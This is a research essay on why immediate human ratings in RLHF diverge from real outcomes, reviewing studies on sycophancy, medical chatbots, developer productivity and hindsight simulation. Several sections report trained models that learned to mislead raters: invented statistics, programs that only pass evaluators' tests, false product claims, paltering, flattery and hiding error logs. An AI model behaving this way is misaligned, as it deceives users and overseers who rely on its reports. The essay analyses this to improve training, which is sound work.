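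People may also reason better about someone else's troubles than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, asked people in relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Those thinking about the friend were more likely to recognise the limits of what they knew, consider other points of view and look for a compromise. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own situation as an outsider would.

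This raises a doubt about OpenAI's advice to InstructGPT's raters to ask which output they would rather receive. Imagining oneself as the asker helps a rater notice what the asker needs when the question is about a television, but it might remove the advantage of being an outsider when the question is about a cheating partner. However, Grossmann and Kross measured how people reasoned, not whether their decisions turned out well, and the friend's situation was imaginary too.

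Choosing for others can introduce its own errors. In *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk*, Polman and Wu (2020) pooled studies of risky choices and found that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would put the average person choosing for someone else at about the 54th percentile of people choosing for themselves. That is too small to disqualify outsiders from judging advice about savings, but it is in the same direction as the result in Nairobi, where people took more risk with imaginary money.

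### Dividing the judgement

An asker knows why they asked, what they have already tried, and about constraints they forgot to mention. Later, they may also know what happened when they used the answer. An outside rater can't learn these facts by being careful, though a fuller description of what the asker needs can provide some of them.

The asker has no natural advantage in judging whether a reply is true, and often asked because they didn't know the answer. An outsider with the table of television features is a better judge of that. The outsider may also resist flattery better, unless they share the asker's misconception. Askers' immediate ratings can also be wrong, as when the false television reply got five stars.

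For some questions, the relevant expertise is knowing how the answer affected the person who asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two annotators from a university counselling programme coded emotional-support replies for how far they endorsed, soothed or reframed. Coding like this can identify a reply that only agrees with a distressed person, whether or not that person liked it, but it can't show whether they felt able to call a friend the next day.

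A developer could ask the person who made the request whether the reply fits their need, and ask an outside rater whether it is true and whether it could hurt anyone. Chouldechova and Mease's design would show how much each group's ratings add. Raters would submit questions they had once put to a chatbot, then judge replies to their own questions and to other people's without knowing which group they were in for the analysis. Giving half of the raters the relevant facts would show whether the people who asked the questions still judge the replies better than outsiders when both can check the truth.

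Outside raters and the people who asked will sometimes disagree. A landlord who asks for a letter to frighten a tenant into leaving is the best judge of whether the letter is what they wanted. An outside rater may rank the same letter last because it would harm the tenant, who neither asked for it nor gets to rate it. A developer who records only which reply won won't see that disagreement.

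## Ratings compared with what happened afterwards

A student finishing a calculus course can say whether the professor explained things well, but not how they will do in next year's aeronautical engineering course, which builds on that calculus. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared students' ratings of professors at the United States Air Force Academy with the students' marks in that course and in the courses that followed.

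The Academy suits such a comparison because it assigns students to professors at random, so strong students can't pick popular teachers. Everyone taking calculus sits the same exams, and each professor marks one question for everyone. All students, including humanities majors, must then take the later courses, some of which are in engineering. The data cover 10,534 students from 2000 to 2007.

Professors whose students did well in calculus got better ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Professors whose students did well in the later courses got worse ratings, with a correlation of −0.31. These figures are easier to read if two professors are treated like a pair of chatbot replies. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the higher-rated professor is the better one with probability

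$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where *r* is the correlation. That gives about 62% for results in calculus and 40% for results later on. The professor who came last for later results had the sixth-best ratings.

Carrell and West could only speculate about the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught closely to it while others spent time on ideas it didn't test. Students of less experienced professors did better in calculus and worse afterwards, which fits this explanation.

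The reversal is less certain than it looks, though. A professor's effect on later marks can be split into a part carried over from calculus and a part that the calculus exam missed:

$$\lambda_{\text{later}} = \rho\,\lambda_{\text{calculus}} + \varphi$$

Here ρ is the share of the gain in calculus marks that lasts into later courses, and φ is everything else the professor taught. Carrell and West estimated ρ by dividing the covariance of the two effects (−0.0004) by the variance of the first (0.0028), which gives −0.14. On that estimate none of the gain lasted, but the covariance was not distinguishable from zero. In an earlier version covering all subjects, they called ratings poor predictors of later results and did not report a reversal. The evidence that ratings predict later learning poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that higher ratings go with less later learning.

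Low motivation probably doesn't explain the ratings, because the students had to take the later courses themselves and so had good reason to want a professor who prepared them well. But when they rated their professors, they couldn't yet know how they would do in those courses. Asking them to rate more carefully would only have measured more precisely how calculus had gone.

### Wrong answers that survive checking

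Sometimes the rater has the missing fact at hand but no time to find it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small language models of the time in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but most adults would need about 15 minutes to read one. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

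Wen and colleagues compared people's verdicts before and after training the models with RLHF. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two chatbots and pick the better answer. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a trial run had shown that people wrote only two or three simple tests of their own.

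| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in points | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In every case, people approved a larger share of the trained models' answers, although those answers were hardly more correct.

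These evaluators had a motive to be right, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story and $1.50 for a wrong one. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on earlier ones. Carelessness also can't explain an error rate of 58.5%, because guessing would be wrong only about half the time. Chance would seldom produce a rate that high over 250 questions, so the arguments were probably steering people towards the wrong option.

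The trained model invented statistics and quotations that people found more convincing than the earlier model's inventions, which were sometimes nonsensical. Its programs were harder to read but passed the tests that people wrote. In one example, only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's own checks, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%.

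Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training behind the story results, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code had cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right.

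Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena preferences and a newer model that reasoned before answering, and they gave both the model and its judge the full story. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model barely beat chance. So in this case preferences did lead the model towards correct answers, once the judge had the full story.

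The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the part with human evaluators. The criticism also doesn't explain the human errors, because the evaluators had the story and still approved more wrong answers. It does weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive mistakes, since a competent developer would normally let the model read the story.

People who ask the questions themselves can find it just as hard to spot an error. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of an illness, such as a severe headache that comes on suddenly at the cinema, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used one of three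 chatbots from 2024. The others used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service's website.

The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they received the whole description. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than people without a chatbot, and they chose the right course of action no more often than people without one. This was partly because users left out symptoms. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, and many users didn't include it in their final answers. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better at identifying the right suggestion than someone choosing at random.

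Two participants described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Each saw only their own reply and could have found it helpful. Another participant justified a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

After the task, people who had used OpenAI's GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on the task. As far as the published procedure shows, nobody had told them the doctors' answers. Participants earned a flat £2.25 and were not really ill, so some may not have tried very hard. But the same was true of the control group, so this doesn't explain why the chatbot users named fewer relevant conditions. Users of the other two chatbots were no more willing than the control group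 to recommend chatbots, so using one doesn't by itself make people more likely to recommend them.

An outside rater reading these conversations might approve a reply that names the right condition among several wrong ones, even if the person who asked then picks a wrong one. Simulating that person may not help much. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it did better than real people, and its success on a given illness predicted theirs only weakly or not at all. This is a reason for caution about simulating outcomes, as Liang and colleagues did with shoppers.

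### The comparison nobody sees

People can also misjudge an outcome they lived through, because they don't see what would have happened otherwise. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had made them faster.

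The developers were working on their own projects, so they had good reason to care about their time. But each developer did each task only once, and a delay of roughly 20 minutes on a typical two-hour task is hard to notice without another attempt at the same task to compare it with.

METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the newcomers were 4% faster, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both are probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and others refused to take part. METR therefore believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

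So developers believed AI sped them up both when it didn't and later, when it probably did. A company relying on their opinion would have had trouble telling when its tools began to save time. The developers may also have been judging something other than time. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI made the work less tiring, they may have been right to like it, and METR's time measurements would not have captured that benefit.

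Learning about past mistakes might make people more cautious. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this was because its staff had the earlier trial in mind, though they may differ from the other respondents in many ways.

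Even asking people weeks later doesn't provide the missing comparison. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a study of 2,302 people by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem of their own with health, work or relationships. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

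Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. Ratings of suggestions about hobbies showed the same difference between people who had followed them and people who hadn't. Perhaps acting on any suggestion lifts people's mood, or perhaps people already doing well are more likely to act. A developer who had collected only the late ratings of the advice might have concluded that it worked.

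The study doesn't show that the advice was useless. It had no group that skipped the chatbot, and its measure of well-being combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and similar matters. Good advice about a job application could easily leave those unchanged after three weeks.

Ratings taken straight after the conversation would have been misleading in a different way. At that point, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for the user's mood at the end of a chat would teach it to steer users away from talking about their problems.

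These people were only a little more selective when they had more at stake. They followed advice least often when their problem was very serious, but even then 62% followed it. They showed no clear difference in how often they followed advice that was more consequential or harder to reverse. Luettgau and colleagues could not assign people serious problems at random, and a language model estimated the stakes of the advice, so this is only a hint that consequences don't automatically improve people's judgement.

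### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested what happens when a chatbot sides with someone who asks for advice about a quarrel. In two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who behaved badly. Each participant took the part of the person the voters had blamed, and read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the voters. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be flattering or not.

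| Experiment | Change in feeling "in the right" after flattery | Change in willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies. They rated the quality of these replies about 9% higher in both the first experiment, with imagined conflicts, and the live conversation, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

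People preferred flattery equally whether the conflict was their own or imagined, though flattery changed their view of their own conflict less, perhaps because they knew more about it. The experiments also differed in format: participants read a single reply in one and had a conversation of eight turns in the other. Still, the results give little support to the idea that raters would stop rewarding flattery if they had a personal stake. The participants who imagined a conflict were putting themselves in the asker's place, much as OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to do.

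Missing information probably contributed. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often. Someone who has never heard the other side can't easily tell that a reply has left it out. But people also enjoy agreement for its own sake, as the theory of expressive choice predicts, and these experiments can't separate the two causes.

The harm is also less firmly established than the preference. Cheng and colleagues asked people just after the conversation what they were willing to do, but did not check whether anyone apologised. In the live experiment, nobody had judged who was to blame for the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to make amends.

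The preference matters because such replies are common. Across 11 leading models, chatbots endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. When the Reddit voters had blamed the person asking, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases. Training on immediate ratings can make this worse, as apparently happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Flattery may also affect what people do. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. However, the researchers looked for that link only after seeing their other results, and their overall measure of sycophancy was not clearly related to whether people followed the advice.

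### Ratings that predicted well

Some ratings in the same studies were informative. The Air Force students could tell who was teaching the current course well. Carrell and West examined six of the questions students answered about their professors, and higher scores on each went with better calculus marks. Lenient marking can't explain this, because the professors marked the exams jointly. The students were picking up small differences, since a professor one standard deviation better than average raised marks by only about 0.6 percentage points.

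Participants in Bean and colleagues' study tended to be more confident in their judgments of how urgent an illness was when those judgments were right. Users of Command R+, the chatbot whose users named the fewest relevant conditions, were less confident than the control group. A developer could therefore learn something from asking people how sure they are, even if they can't say which part of the reply was wrong.

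The developers in METR's second trial seem to have known which tasks suited AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) re-analysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected it to shorten substantially. They made these predictions before they knew whether they would be allowed to use AI, so the results could not have influenced them. The estimates are rough because METR's own figures were uncertain. But they suggest that people can misjudge a tool's average benefit and still rank tasks in roughly the right order, as with any bias that shifts all judgements by the same amount.

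People also reject some bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People rarely adopted advice that came with poor reasons. Spotting a weak argument, unlike spotting an invented statistic, requires only a careful reading of the reply.

In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program worked, which is far better than chance. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with whether it passed the two easiest tests, and 0.63 with each other. So the evaluators detected many bad programs, but their verdicts matched each other more closely than they matched whether the programs worked. A developer who measured the quality of ratings by agreement alone would overestimate it.

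Straight after the conversation, participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study rated how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising the advice was, and said whether they intended to follow it. Their intention was by far the best predictor of whether they later reported following it. They were also slightly more likely to report following advice they had rated as more surprising, but their ratings of concreteness, safety and value did not clearly predict whether they would report following it.

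People know their own plans better than they know the quality of advice, so a developer who wants to predict what users will do should ask them directly. An outside rater can't answer for them. But users' answers don't show whether their plans are good. The shopper who got the false reply about the television would probably have said they intended to buy it, and the prediction would have been correct.

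## Showing raters simulated outcomes before they judge

The shopper might rate the chatbot very differently a month after buying the television. But to collect that later rating, a developer has to wait and let some shoppers buy the wrong television. Liang and colleagues instead use a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates what would follow from the user's decision. The rater judges the chatbot only after seeing the simulated outcome.

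### Foresight and hindsight

Someone who rates a reply immediately has to predict what will come of it. Liang and colleagues start from what a course of events is worth to the user:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The conversation ends at step *k*. After that, *s*ₜ is the state of the world at each step, *a*ₜ is what the user does, *r* is the benefit to the user, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Let *z* be the user's state of mind after the conversation, and let *EU*(*s*, *z*) be the average of *U* when the world starts in state *s* and the user acts on *z*. The foresight value and the hindsight value are then

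$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The only difference is that the foresight value takes the state of the world from *b*, the user's beliefs, which the chatbot has just influenced, while the hindsight value takes it from *P*, the simulator's probabilities. The user's beliefs still affect the hindsight value because they determine what the user buys, but they no longer determine how good the purchase looks.

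Suppose the right television is worth 1 to the shopper, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. The false reply leaves the shopper 95% sure that option A has 8K resolution, so its foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. After the truthful reply, the shopper buys nothing, so its value is 0. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the false reply, and does so more strongly if the reply makes the shopper more certain. At 99% certainty, its value rises to 0.98. A simulation based on the television's actual 4K resolution gives the false reply a value of −1, however well the chatbot words it.

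### From a purchase to a preference label

Liang and colleagues tried the method in three settings, where chatbots advised people on products, restaurants or online courses. Every product had a price and eight features, and the chatbot's information listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer required one feature, such as 8K resolution.

Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, played the customer, who talked to the chatbots of two stores that sold the same kind of product. At each store, the customer bought one of three options or nothing. For ordinary RLHF, the customer then chose the store with the more satisfactory service. For RLHS, Llama-3.1-70B also simulated the result of each purchase, and the customer chose between the stores after seeing the results. With "partial" hindsight, the customer saw information about the product they had bought, and with "oracle"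 hindsight, they saw full information about all the options.

The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons to train each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and kept another 1,000 for validation. They tested the chatbots on 1,200 new scenarios and scored each customer's decision on what they call true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,438 scores 0.77.

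The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with the simulated customers' satisfaction rescaled so that the top rating is 1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, while direct preference optimization does not use one.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
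| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have been better off buying nothing. PPO made this problem worse, possibly because it lets the chatbot try new replies during training and find more persuasive ones than those in the original comparisons.

The effects carried over to other tasks but were much smaller there. On a set of tests for made-up content, where higher scores are better, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after ordinary RLHF and 0.50 after RLHS.

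Training with partial hindsight did not penalize one kind of bad advice. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only option A did. The customer bought option A, and partial hindsight would have confirmed that its racks were adjustable. Like the developers in METR's trial, the customer could not see how the alternative would have turned out. A simulation can show that alternative with little extra effort, which real life cannot, but only if its developer includes it.

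### How wrong the simulator can be

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate. Its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot wrote, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for manipulating them. A developer can ensure this independence by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

If the simulator did read the conversation, it might treat the chatbot's false claim as true and describe the shopper enjoying an 8K picture. The rater would then be judging the chatbot's promise a second time, now presented as a fact. Suppose the simulator treats the claim as true 90% of the time. The false reply then earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, almost as much as it did from immediate ratings. Training would also push that 90% upwards, because wording that makes the simulator more likely to treat the claim as true earns more reward.

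Leaving out the conversation prevents this, but it doesn't make every error harmless, because the reply still affects what the user does. Let π(*a* | *y*) be the chance that the user takes action *a* after reply *y*, let *U*(*a*) be the true value of that action, and let *e*(*a*) be the simulator's average error about it. The reply's average score is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid y)\,\big[\,U(a) + e(a)\,\big]$$

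A level bias in the simulator does no harm, as with raters, but an interaction bias lets the chatbot earn a higher score by steering people towards the actions the simulator overrates most.

Suppose the simulator has no access to the conversation but 20% of the time mistakes the 4K television for an 8K one. A false reply that leads the shopper to buy it scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the truthful reply's 0. At an error rate of 60%, the false reply scores 0.2, which is better than the truthful one. The chatbot can't raise the error rate by writing more persuasively, but over many products it can learn which ones the simulator overrates.

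So the simulator's errors must be independent of the wording and too small to reverse the ranking of the actions that replies lead to. Liang and colleagues partly tested the second condition by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot's own model. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They could test the first condition by training one chatbot with a simulator that reads the conversation and another with one that doesn't, and comparing what customers buy.

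The theorem in their appendix concerns a different question, which is how far into the future a rater needs to see. If a rater sees *N* steps of the outcome, the chance that they prefer one course of events to another lies within the range

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\Delta R \pm \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}\right)\right)$$

where Δ*R* is the true difference in value, β is how sensitive the rater is to differences, and *r* ranges from its lowest to its highest possible value at each step. With γ at 0.9 and benefits between 0 and 1, the uncertain term is 9 when the rater sees no further steps, about 1.1 after 20 and about 0.05 after 50. Longer hindsight therefore brings raters close to the choices they would make if they saw everything. But the theorem assumes that the steps they see are correct, so it gives no protection against a bad simulator.

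### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then tested the two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States, using ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set. Each person had to find a product that had a required feature, with help from either the chatbot trained on immediate feedback or the one trained with partial hindsight. They could ask about the feature or the price and read replies the chatbot had generated beforehand. After buying something or leaving, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

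| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that compared the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. Those ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility among users of the RLHF chatbot, but they did correlate with it among users of the other chatbot, presumably because a truthful chatbot gives people a better idea of what they are buying.

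The drop in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is unsurprising, because the researchers had told people that the feature was an absolute requirement and then told some of them that their product lacked it. True utility is better evidence, because it depends on what people bought before they learned the result. The averages and spreads in the two groups imply that about half the people advised by the RLHF chatbot bought a product without the required feature, compared with about a tenth or fewer of the others.

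Participants in the study bought televisions only hypothetically, and they earned a flat $1.10 for about five minutes, whatever they chose. Buyers who lowered their ratings therefore did so because of what they had learned, not because they had lost anything. The simulated customers who provided the training labels had nothing at stake either. The method needed only one of the four links between a rater and an outcome, which is seeing the outcome. The study can't show whether a personal stake would have improved the ratings further, since no group had one.

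The researchers' statistical tests treat the 200 people as independent, but everyone who asked the same chatbot the same question in a given scenario read the same prepared reply. There were only ten scenarios, so the results are weaker evidence about other products than the number of participants suggests. Still, the hindsight chatbot did better fairly consistently across the ten.

It is also unclear how much the simulation itself contributed. Raters lacked a fact that was in the store's product table, and the company could have shown them the table instead. Training a third chatbot on labels from raters who saw the table but no simulated purchase would test this. If that chatbot did as well as the one trained with simulation, simulation would be worth doing only when the fact raters lack is about what the user does next.

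### What the chatbots learned to say

In a later paper, *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the RLHF chatbots misled people. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for the truth. They made three versions of each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version, lacked it in another, and came with no information about it in the third. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed the product had the feature.

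| What the chatbot's information said | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF didn't seem to make the model worse at identifying the truth. When the researchers tested it on the facts with multiple-choice questions, the probabilities it assigned had not deteriorated in the way its statements to customers had. But the connection between those probabilities and its statements had weakened.

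The chatbots also paltered more, meaning they misled people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before RLHF, paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the customer's true utility. Afterwards the drop was 0.89, larger than for claims made without evidence. Because every sentence is true, a rater who checks each one against the product table can miss paltering, but is more likely to notice it after seeing that the customer ended up with the wrong product.

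The paltering figures depend on a language model's judgements of what counts as paltering. That model agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the judges agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios, but only by about 8% in a broader set of 100 assistant roles and about 4% on political questions. The shopping scenarios seem unusually favourable to false promises, since the chatbot had the facts, the customer didn't, and good news earned a better rating.

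### Careful raters who see only part of what happened

This can happen even when raters are careful. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) proves a general result about raters who judge honestly but see only part of what an AI did. In the paper's example, an assistant tries to install software, fails, and can either leave the error message in the log or hide it. The rater sees only the log, and a log without errors looks better, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors unless the rater is suspicious enough.

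Let *J* be how good a way of behaving really is on average, and *J*ₒ how good it looks to the rater. Let π\* be the behaviour that is truly best, and πₒ a worse one that looks best. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, put the core of the argument in one line:

$$\big[J_o(\pi_o) - J(\pi_o)\big] - \big[J_o(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)\big] \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_o) \;>\; 0$$

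Each bracket is how much the rater overestimates a behaviour minus how much they underestimate it. Since πₒ is worse but looks at least as good, its bracket must be larger. That can happen because raters overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or because they underestimate it less, which can lead to overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work and leave no time to plan the next steps. A chatbot might similarly make a short answer hard to find by surrounding it with evidence of how carefully it worked.

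The false reply about the television is a case of deceptive inflation. Liang and colleagues regard their problem as different from the one Lang and colleagues study, which is what raters can't see during an interaction. Hindsight simulation addresses people's wrong predictions about the interaction's consequences. The two problems overlap in the shop example, because the television's resolution is already fixed but the customer discovers it only after buying.

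Lang and colleagues also tried a remedy that gives raters no extra information but accounts for what they don't know when interpreting their labels. In four small tests with simulated raters whose beliefs were known exactly, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted version found it three times. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels didn't contain enough information to identify the best behaviour.

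Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea further in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They discuss an early experiment in which raters approved a video of a simulated robot hand because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat their approval as support for grasping the ball instead of hovering near it. In the same way, a vote for the false television reply would count as evidence that people want 8K resolution, not that the reply was good. This method takes fewer resources than simulating outcomes, but the developer has to know what raters believed. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but they have not yet tried this in practice.

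To keep their analysis simple, Lang and colleagues left out AIs that report on their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing. A simulator that reads the chatbot's conversation would bring this problem back.

### Simulated people and longer consequences

In RLHS, a language model also stands in for the person who acts on the advice. To check whether it was a good substitute, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten pairs of stores. The model's preference matched the majority's all ten times, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But a model that agreed with the majority on only three-quarters of such pairs would still have about a 6% chance of matching it on all ten. A majority vote also hides how much individuals differ.

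In the shopping study, simulated customers seemed easier to please than real people. They gave mostly top ratings to the Llama-2-7B chatbot trained on immediate feedback, while real people gave its Llama-3-8B counterpart an average of only 3.74. The comparison is rough because the chatbots are different. But if simulated customers are easier to please, they may have rewarded false promises more than human raters would have, and so made ordinary RLHF look worse than it is.

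Other research also found simulated users too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users shared more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often gave higher ratings. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. It also found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes might therefore serve these customers worse without the simulation revealing it.

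This matters more when an outcome depends on what the user does over several days. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients did better than real ones at getting a diagnosis out of a chatbot, so a simulator might show a worried person identifying the right condition when a real person would have missed it. The rater would then approve a confusing reply because the simulated user succeeded with it.

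In the shop, the simulator had to predict only one step, whether the product met the requirement. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the results of actions on a computer, and found that the models identified the next state well but did much worse over whole procedures. If errors are independent, a simulator that predicts each step correctly 95% of the time would get every step of a twenty-step repair right only 36% of the time.

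Longer simulations can still raise possibilities that a rater should consider. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) uses simulated consequences to improve an answer before anyone receives it. In one test, the researchers described a decision like the one behind Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, without giving the date or names. The model's first answer missed the danger, but its answer after the simulation warned of the legal and reputational risks. This is a single case, and the model may have recognised the scandal anyway.

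Plausibility is enough for a warning of this kind, but a preference label must correctly identify which reply turns out better. For purchases, a developer can check the simulator against the product table and a sample of real returns. Developers have no such table for advice about a quarrel or a career, and the simulator may only repeat what people commonly expect, which the rater could have guessed without it.

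## Training on outcomes observed in use

A developer who doesn't trust simulated outcomes can wait for real ones and train on those. Companies and researchers have tried this with forecasts, computer code and everyday chatbot conversations. It has worked best where the model can't influence the outcome that determines its reward.

### Forecasts of public events

Elections and court rulings have public results, so nobody has to judge whether a forecast was right. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about events that had already happened. For each question, the model read only news from before a cutoff date and estimated the probability four separate times. A second language model looked up the result. Training then strengthened the reasoning behind forecasts that scored better than the average of the four, and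 weakened the rest.

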